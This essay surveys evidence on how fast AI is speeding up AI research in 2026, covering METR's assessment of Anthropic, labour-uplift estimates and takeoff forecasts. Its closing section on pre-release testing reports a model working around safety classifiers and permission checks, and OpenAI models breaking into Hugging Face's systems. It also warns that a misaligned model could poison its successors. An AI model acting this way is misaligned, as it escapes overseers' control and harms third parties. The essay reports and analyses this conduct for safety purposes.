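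OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, although its compute had grown too. Agents solved so many technical problems that attendance at some teams' help sessions fell, and one team stopped holding them. But high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Someone had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity, because the work that is hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck. Code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, where engineers struggle to review code as fast as AI writes it.

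Both companies sell the tools in question, so high figures serve as advertising. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November. But a high figure can also be inconvenient, because it may trigger a company's own safety commitments or strengthen calls for regulation. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report Anthropic wrote in August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up of its research as large but less than twofold. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

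### Research with little supervision

Automating the whole research cycle also requires AI to decide what to do. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much research AI leads. The share of research work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that the company wants to track AI's shift from collaborating to making consequential choices, such as which direction research takes. The measure does not account for how valuable the work was, so it does not translate directly into a speed-up.

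Anthropic also tested models' research judgement directly. It found 129 moments at which one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared their answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred the answer from the best model of November 2025 51 per cent of the time, and the answer from the best model of April 2026 64 per cent of the time. This selection favoured the models, because Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher went wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 per cent of the time.

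The experiment that Salvaggio described had less encouraging results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports "shadow evaluations" in which agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute for each. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' authors clearly rejected both attempts. One recurring failure was poor judgement about what makes research good enough to publish.

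Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who already have their own answer may judge another too strictly. But the result fits OpenAI's finding that agents do little high-level planning. It also doesn't contradict Anthropic's 26 per cent, because a company can hand over a lot of research with clear goals to AI while its staff handle the open-ended questions.

Even when the goal is clear, automatic tests can make AI look more useful than it is. In a March 2026 study from METR's *Notes*, a series of informal research updates, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that had passed the tests in a standard software benchmark.

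### How much faster do people work?

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people in its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was a fourfold gain, though Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR (2026) also runs its own surveys, but warns that people struggle to answer complex questions about quantities accurately.

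Developers can be wrong about whether AI speeds up their work. In an early 2025 trial, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19 per cent longer when they could, although they had expected AI to save them time and still believed afterwards that it had.

That result is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but many developers did not want to work without AI. Those who expected the most from AI stayed out of the study, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back some tasks that they did not want to do without it. METR (2026) therefore thinks its new estimate of the benefit is probably too low. As AI gets more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, which will make an unbiased trial harder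 to run.

Other researchers have tried to estimate indirectly how much AI increases staff productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, disputed the fourfold figure. Its low-confidence best guess was that AI made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast overall and 1.75 times as fast at research engineering.

In July, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) started instead from the eightfold increase in code. How much that helps depends on how important code is to a researcher's output. If code had a weight of one third in the formula economists commonly use, eight times as much code would double output, because the cube root of eight is two. Kwa argued that standard assumptions imply an uplift above two, but he listed several ways this could be wrong. AI might use more than twice as many lines to do the same thing, or much of the new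 code might be worth only 5 to 20 per cent as much as ordinary code. Some researchers might also be producing code mainly because it is fun.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, measured the pace of progress itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes how the evaluators worked. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models themselves. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of the company's models.

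The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which included models the company never released. METR could date these models by when most employees gained access to them. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

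The ratio falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. It also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the wider comparison understates Anthropic's progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress, but that including internal models rules this out.

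The evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration in Anthropic's model improvement. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though they called this substantially uncertain. The 80 per cent is a share of the added speed, so if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase and other factors contributed 0.2. Without AI, Anthropic would then have been improving its models at 1.2 times the old pace, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

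METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the start of the acceleration in late 2025. This fits Anthropic's explanation from earlier in 2026, when its index first bent upwards. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the measure, the company attributed the bend to advances by human researchers. The two accounts are compatible if people started the acceleration and AI has sustained it.

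Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the evaluators saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind that finding is also redacted, so outsiders cannot check it either.

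The evaluators disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work. They also acknowledged that METR could lose access to companies in future by criticizing redactions.

The study can show that one company's index rose faster after a certain date, but it has no comparison group, so the claim that AI caused the change rests on the evaluators' judgement of evidence that few people have seen. Comparing the average pace in two periods also does not establish that the pace is still rising. Companies' best models are approaching the top scores on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, likewise warn that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

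A model's score on the index also does not yet include the model's own contribution to research, because it reflects the work that went into building the model, much of which people did with the help of earlier, weaker models. In October 2026, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

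### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) estimates a labour uplift of about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The calculation treats capability as training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose each used to double twice a year, for a total of four doublings. To reach eight a year while compute still doubles twice, algorithmic efficiency must double six times, or three times as often as before. If algorithmic efficiency had instead accounted for two thirds of the earlier progress, it would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

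This step assumes that a point on the index always represents the same percentage gain in training compute or efficiency. That would be false if recent training methods especially improved performance on tasks with checkable answers, the kind benchmarks contain. Scores could then rise twice as fast without software improving 2.5 times as fast in general.

Researchers also need experiments to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 1. Under these assumptions, research speeds up by the square root of the labour uplift, so making it two to three times as fast requires a labour uplift of four to nine times.

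The result depends heavily on these two choices. If labour's share were one third, the value that Ho and Whitfill use, the uplift would have to be between 8 and 27. With equal shares and a σ of 2, an uplift between 3.3 and 6.1 would be enough, but with equal shares and a σ of 0.5, even unlimited labour could at most double research output, so it could not explain a threefold speed-up. Labour would have to explain less if some of the speed-up came from faster growth in experiment compute, which is possible. The published finding that compute did not cause the acceleration concerns training compute, so it does not rule this out.

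The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. When progress speeds up, researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner, so they need a growing uplift to keep the new pace. An uplift of 6.25 makes software progress 2.5 times as fast. If efficiency previously grew 2.5-fold a year, then after six months at the faster pace it has doubled about one extra time. As a rough estimate, using the earlier example value of 0.4 for β, that extra doubling makes further progress 1.32 times as hard. Because research rises only with the square root of labour, the uplift must grow by a factor of 1.32², or 1.74, to about 11.

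Cotra estimates an uplift of roughly ten and says that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. An uplift of ten means that researchers get ten days' work done in one day. This is a larger gain than turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people get in each other's way and duplicate work. This step assumes that the company has not started hiring faster and that AI has not opened up many new easy discoveries.

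If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration, as guessed, it only has to make software progress about twice as fast as it would otherwise be, which lowers the uplift needed at the start to between about four and five. After six months, harder problems would raise the uplift needed to around seven or eight. Kwa's earlier rule of thumb, that research and development would go twice as fast at an uplift of about 3.5, is close to what the square-root rule alone gives, so most of the gap between 3.5 and ten comes from training compute and harder ideas.

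As a check, Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic staff of a 12-fold uplift from their internal models. That is strikingly close to the tenfold estimate, but the reports are weak support because developers in METR's first trial could not tell whether AI had made them faster or slower. Someone who finds a tenfold uplift unbelievable can also use the same argument to conclude that AI has not doubled the pace.

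### Which estimates fit together

Under the same assumptions, each estimate of labour uplift implies an acceleration of overall progress. The figures in the table rest on the assumption that software supplies between half and two thirds of normal progress. They don't account for new ideas becoming harder to find, so they are somewhat too high for an acceleration that has lasted many months.

| Estimate | Labour uplift | Speed-up of software progress | Speed-up of AI progress as a whole |
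|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, April 2026 | 1.55 | 1.2 | 1.1–1.2 |
| Kwa's lower limit, July 2026 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Anthropic's staff poll, March 2026 | 4 | 2 | 1.5–1.7 |
| Cotra's inference, November 2026 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.1–2.4 |
| Anthropic staff, informal reports | 12 | 3.5 | 2.2–2.6 |

The cautious estimates from spring and summer are consistent with an acceleration of 10 to 30 per cent. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who advised Cotra on the modelling, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Those figures are hard to reconcile with a doubling, but not far from the ratio of 1.4 that METR found across all developers. That ratio would require an uplift of about three. Some of the difference may reflect real change, because models improved a lot between April and October.

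The shadow evaluations do not settle which estimate is right. AI that fails at choosing research questions could still make researchers much faster by speeding up coding, debugging and experiments, as long as people can choose the questions quickly. But if researchers spent even a fifth of their original working time on decisions that AI could not speed up, they could become at most five times as fast. A tenfold uplift would require AI to have cut the time they spend on almost everything, including thinking about what to try next.

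Research output is a more independent measure of speedup than benchmarks or people's sense of their own productivity. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, writing in METR's *Notes*, examined public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. But these records also reflect how many people are looking for discoveries, and they omit the improvements that AI companies keep secret, which matter most to the feedback loop.

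Revenue is a poorer guide, because combined revenue growth can speed up even when no single company's growth does. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, combined growth would have sped up even if each company had kept growing at the same rate.

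Even a tenfold labour uplift would not prove that the loop sustains itself. At equal shares, it raises total research effort 3.2-fold, at least double the increase implied by Naam's sceptical estimate. But spread over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, the 3.2-fold increase is only about 7 per cent a point, and less if the count includes newer models. Cunningham and colleagues put the requirement for self-sustaining acceleration at 15 per cent a point if r is 1. Under the more favourable estimates of returns to research, it would be around 7 or 8 per cent. A doubled pace is therefore possible whether or not the loop sustains itself.

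## How fast a takeoff would be

The speed of a takeoff is measured by the time between two milestones, which forecasters choose differently. Bostrom measured from when a machine matches an ordinary adult who has access to today's information and tools to when it far exceeds the combined intellectual power of humanity. He called a takeoff fast if this takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. He chose these classes because they differ in what people could do during the takeoff. Governments could found and test new institutions during a slow takeoff, but only preparations already in place would help in a fast one.

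In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Growth of 3, 3, 20 and 60 per cent in successive years would be just enough for the four-year doubling. The economy now grows by about 3 per cent a year and takes more than twenty years to double, so even a slow takeoff would be unlike anything in history.

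Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought people would build and use a slightly worse version of any powerful system first. If those weaker systems transform the economy, a slow takeoff changes the world sooner than one in which nothing happens until a single decisive invention. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

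Other measures of takeoff speed don't involve the economy. For example, METR (2025) asked forecasters how likely it was that AI progress would become more than three times as fast once AI matched top human researchers.

### Duration, jumps and leads

"Fast or slow" combines three separate questions: how long the takeoff lasts, whether it includes a sudden jump, and whether one project pulls far ahead of the rest. A jump is a single step much larger than the earlier trend would predict. One could occur during a takeoff that lasts decades, while a three-month takeoff could be smooth, with each week's model only a little better than the last.

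How far one project is ahead of another depends on the pace of progress as well as the time between them. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the best Chinese models about seven months behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the leader's pace doubles and the gap stays at seven months, the leader is ahead by 14 months of progress at the old pace. If its pace increases tenfold, it is ahead by almost six years of progress at the old pace. A short takeoff can therefore give one project a decisive advantage even if the gap in months never grows.

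### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether a takeoff would happen inside one project or across the whole economy. Both expected it to be very fast. Yudkowsky predicted a "fast, local" rise in ability over weeks or hours. Hanson thought the next change in the economy could make it double within weeks or months, much as farming and industry had each raised the growth rate.

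Yudkowsky argued that a small team might find a few key insights into how intelligence works. Human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans went to the moon, so a modest change in design can make an enormous difference in ability. A system that rewrites itself could then use each improvement to make the next without outside help. He also doubted that rival projects could trade improvements, because a component built for one design would rarely work in another.

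Hanson answered that innovation mostly consists of many small improvements, made by many firms that buy, copy and adapt each other's work. One team's improvements would be tiny compared with what it could get from the rest of the world. He also thought that a capable mind needs vast knowledge more than a clever design, and he admired Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades entering common-sense facts by hand.

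Later events support parts of each position. Leading AI companies need thousands of staff and enormous data centres, far more than the small team Yudkowsky envisioned. Hanson was right that the systems would need huge amounts of human knowledge, but they acquired it through one general learning method rather than hand-entered facts. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero took days to surpass everything people had learned about Go, without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his view, while Hanson replied that success at one narrow game is weak evidence about general ability.

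Improvements have also spread easily between developers. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and every leading developer adopted it. Tadepalli (2026) gives a more recent example in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. Many observers, including Tadepalli, had written off Google DeepMind because they assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic would stay ahead with their stronger internal models. DeepMind's Gemini 4 models then closed most of the gap between publicly released models. This counts against the idea that having AI that is better at research already secures a lasting lead, although the gap between unreleased models may still be wide.

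Yudkowsky's side is supported by the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, which comes largely from inside the company. Developers may also share fewer ideas, since Anthropic redacted parts of that study to avoid helping other developers. Neither man's view fits a small group of very large companies that copy each other's published methods and hide their newest ones.

### Forecasts of the length and size

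Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, defined takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20 per cent of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of it. Davidson's central guess was that the second milestone would take about 10,000 times as much effective training compute as the first. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, crossing that gap would take four years. Rising investment and partly automated research would shorten this, and Davidson's median estimate was about three years, with a one-in-four chance of less than one. In 2023 there were hardly any measurements of how much research AI could do, so the estimate relied heavily on assumptions about automation.

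Two years later, Davidson and Houlden estimated how much progress a software-driven explosion would produce in a given time once AI can do all the research. They ran their model many times, each time drawing the returns to research, the ceiling on software and the initial jump in speed from ranges they found plausible. The initial jump, when AI takes over from the human researchers, ranged from 2-fold to 32-fold. They gave about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years' worth of progress at the recent pace would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years' worth would happen in one.

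These figures suggest that an intelligence explosion would take months or years, much slower than the hours or days Bostrom described. They are only as reliable as the estimate of r, and the data don't settle whether r is above or below 1.

### *AI 2027* and its authors' grades

*AI 2027* (April 2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. In the story, AI takes over all of OpenBrain's coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent around the end of that year.

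The scenario's timeline is based on estimates of how long people alone would need for each step, divided by the speed-up from the AI available at the time. A commenter on the blog Interconnects reconstructed the argument and suggested that, once AI can do all the coding, unassisted people might need five years to automate the rest of AI research. In the scenario, AI makes algorithmic progress five times as fast at the start of that step and 25 times as fast at the end. If the multiplier rises at a constant rate, it averages 15, so five years of work takes four months. The result therefore depends on the multipliers at least as much as on the five-year estimate.

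Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, described the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, though newspapers often treated it as a confident forecast. Kokotajlo's median had already moved later, to 2028, and other members of the team had later medians than his. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project also denied ever having been confident that human-level AI would arrive in 2027.

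*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. The best score on a standard software benchmark in mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent, while the scenario had predicted 85. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, was slightly ahead of the prediction. With more data, they later raised the overall figure to about 75 per cent, and in August they put it at between 70 and 90.

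An average like this can hide the quantity that matters most, which is how much AI speeds up research. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the authors' own estimate, this speed-up was only 17 per cent of what they had predicted. Most of the other measures concerned things like benchmark scores and data centres. One author replied that revenue, a measure of real use, had since overtaken the prediction.

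The group's forecasts moved a good deal in the meantime. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), released that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's old model had, in large part because it predicted smaller speed-ups before that point. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that rapid progress in coding agents had brought Kokotajlo's median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), his median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. These forecasts were very uncertain, and Lifland gave a one-in-ten chance that full automation of coding would come after October 2070.

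The August model also produced slower takeoffs than the previous one, because it now simulated the training runs that turn a software improvement into a better AI model. Halstead manually gave a quarter of the simulated takeoffs a minimum length of six months, to allow for steps that have to happen in order. Others got a maximum of two, five or ten years, to allow for AI that also speeds up hardware production.

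### How one report moved the forecast to 2027

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, the group changed its forecast again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Its members now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, and he gave only a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group's members also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028.

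The update starts from METR's estimates that progress had become 1.9 times as fast as its historical rate and that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the increase. Eighty per cent of 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, when the group reproduced the *AI 2027* scenario in its model, the pace reached 1.7 only around April 2027, so actual progress was about five months ahead of the scenario.

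The authors then estimated when the superhuman researcher would arrive in several ways.

| Method | Median or projected date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in labour uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
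| Extend the rise in uplift per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that reach a pace of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because all the methods draw on evidence from Anthropic. The full model gives the earliest date partly because it lets automation speed up further automation. Adding the requirement that AI's contribution was only 1.2-fold in May moved the date later, because fewer of the remaining runs had very rapid growth.

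That last method keeps simulated histories that the authors had considered very unlikely. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave a chance below 4 per cent that AI would raise the pace to 1.7 times normal or more by November, largely because of its inputs. Kokotajlo assumed that AI made coding twice as fast and that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months. After three months, coding would then be about 2.5 times as fast as normal. Even if all other research work sped up equally, the square-root rule that Cotra uses would put overall progress at only 1.3 to 1.4 times its normal pace. A pace of 1.7 would require a labour uplift of at least four.

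Anthropic's staff had already reported a fourfold uplift in the spring, and their answers implied that the gain was doubling about every two months. The group had discounted these answers because employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. That was reasonable given how badly developers had judged their own speed in METR's first trial, but it made the model unlikely to predict what METR later reported. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues considered changing both the model's inputs and its structure but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

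As 凤凰网 notes, a published curve supports the 1.9, but the 1.7 also depends on the redacted evidence for AI's share. The same uplift was far behind schedule in February but ahead of it in November. Either AI's contribution grew extremely quickly in between, or at least one of the two estimates is badly wrong.

### Doubts about the new forecast

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later gave several reasons not to expect superintelligence in 2027. One concerns compute for experiments, which has probably grown faster than before because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. If growth in experiment compute had doubled, that alone could have made overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

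A large uplift would also have implausible consequences. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40 per cent of their team's staff or 30 per cent of its compute. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3 times. But OpenAI's question compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so the uplift compared with no AI at all must be higher.

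*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of notes that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, offers a different explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. The pace was roughly steady before and after that change. Anthropic's models show the same pattern about a year later. Coding agents were still too weak for anyone to credit them with the first acceleration, so the second could be the same one-off gain arriving late. If so, the doubling doesn't suggest that the pace will double again. METR attributes the acceleration to AI, which contradicts this explanation, but its reasons are redacted.

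The forecast also depends on how quickly AI acquires the less measurable parts of research judgement. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) uses a model derived from the group's own, in which researchers must judge which small experiments will work at full scale and whether a better score reflects anything of real value. AI gets quick feedback on the first kind of judgement, but the second is hard to check. If both improve equally fast, AI surpasses top experts in June 2027 in the model. If the second improves a sixth as fast, the date becomes February 2029.

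These doubts have to be weighed against most forecasters' record of expecting AI to improve too slowly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on world events, underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen. This supports short forecasts, but a good record of predicting how fast AI improved does not establish what happens after full automation.

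### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea of a takeoff altogether. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which were "normal" in the sense that they changed almost everything over decades while people stayed in control of them.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates better AI methods from the products built on them, and both from the slower work of learning to use those products in organizations. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades. Hospitals, courts and banks have good reasons to be slower still, since mistakes there can do serious harm and the law requires care. Passing a bar exam is also weak evidence that a model can do a lawyer's job, because exams test what is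 easy to test.

The essay argues, in response to the intelligence explosion hypothesis, that much useful knowledge comes only from acting in the world. Self-driving cars needed many years on real roads, where each small expansion produced the data for the next, and a cleverer designer could not have skipped them. A company might therefore automate its research and get very rapid gains on research tasks, while its systems learned medicine, management or politics only as fast as real deployments allowed.

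Evidence from 2026 supports the view that benchmarks overstate the length of task AI can complete at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates of this length with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks AI completed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The lengths implied by *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as the tasks at either company. The gap at OpenAI also widened between June and October.

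The argument is strong against forecasts of sudden economic growth but weaker against an explosion inside an AI company, where the inventors are also the users and don't need approval from regulators or customers to adopt a new tool. A company's research could speed up for a year without visibly changing national output. By Christiano's test, the takeoff might then count as slow, or as not yet begun, even if the systems inside the company were already far beyond human level. Tadepalli points out that METR's report concerns only the automation of AI research. Someone who thinks that getting from there to general superintelligence requires data from the rest of the world would have no reason to change their mind after reading it.

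*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), written by members of both camps, sets out points on which they agree. Both accept that AI will behave like a normal technology until a much stronger kind exists, and that the stronger kind would not be normal if developers built and deployed it soon. They also expect AI to master most existing benchmarks before long, so high scores alone will not show which camp is right.

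### What each side should see by the end of 2028

If *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al.) is right, the pace of progress should keep rising. Anthropic's index went from gaining about 15 points a year to about 29. If the gain stays at 29, the index will rise by 58 points in two years. If the annual rate instead rises smoothly, doubling every year, the index will rise by about 125. The two paths will be hard to tell apart at first, since they differ by only about three points after six months. A steady 29 would fit nostalgebraist's view that the speedup was a one-off gain, while a rate that kept rising would count heavily against it. Distinguishing the two will require harder benchmarks than today's.

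They should also see companies stop needing human researchers, first for running experiments and then for choosing them, and see new models arrive more often. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Anthropic's prediction of extremely powerful AI by early 2027 can be checked sooner. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected events to have clearly refuted it by mid-2027.

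If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, human researchers will still direct research in 2028, and companies will compete to hire them. AI will do far better on benchmarks than on long, messy assignments, and rich economies will grow at close to their usual rates. Those growth rates alone would not refute the forecasters, because they expect the change to begin inside AI companies. Fully automated research that kept speeding up would seriously challenge Narayanan and Kapoor's account, especially if the resulting systems also mastered fields in which they had little practice.

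All the forecasts for 2027 assume that developers work as fast as is technically possible. If companies or governments slow the work, the lack of a takeoff in 2028 would not be evidence that the feedback loop was weak.

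## What fast progress does to testing before release

Pre-deployment testing works best when models improve little while the tests run. In an intelligence explosion, models would improve substantially during testing, and some of the problems this causes had already appeared by 2026.

### How companies test a model now

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the testing process in detail. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra protections against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted users get direct access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic saves snapshots of a model during training and runs most of its tests on the final one.

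Tests of dangerous abilities check whether the model reaches certain capability thresholds. Anthropic concluded that this model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Tests of behaviour measure what a model tends to do, such as how often it misleads users, ignores explicit limits or helps people misuse it.

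Anthropic runs most tests itself, but outside evaluators also take part. METR, for example, tested the model's ability to do AI research, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's view that the risk from automated research was still low. The company considers the outside findings when it decides whether to launch. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

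This procedure protects people only if five assumptions hold:

- Danger begins when the company releases the model.
- The model that the company tested is the one that will act.
- Testing is quick compared with progress.
- The tests can still tell a more dangerous model from a less dangerous one.
- The company can put mistakes right afterwards.

None of these has ever been entirely true, but slow progress keeps the resulting errors small.

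### Danger can begin before release

In a software-driven intelligence explosion, the model that matters most is the one doing research inside the company. Testing it just before release is too late, because the company is already using it. Toner and colleagues add that faster research could widen the gap between the best internal and public systems, making it harder for outsiders to help manage the risks.

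Testing before release also misses models that a company never releases. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of the models involved was a research prototype it had never planned to release.

A model that does research can cause harm that a customer's chatbot cannot, because it may write the code that trains its successor or select the training data. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could "poison" its successors this way. The number of internal copies also matters. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, apparently to finish the user's task. This happened in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored outputs, but a heavily automated laboratory could produce many millions of outputs, and that rate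 would allow up to 100 cases per million.

### The model changes after its tests

A company can keep fine-tuning a model after testing it, or give it new tools and a better harness. Suppose it makes one change a week and each adds half a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. After eight weeks the model scores four points higher than the version the company tested, although no single change seemed large enough to justify new tests. If AI proposes and carries out the changes, they could come much faster.

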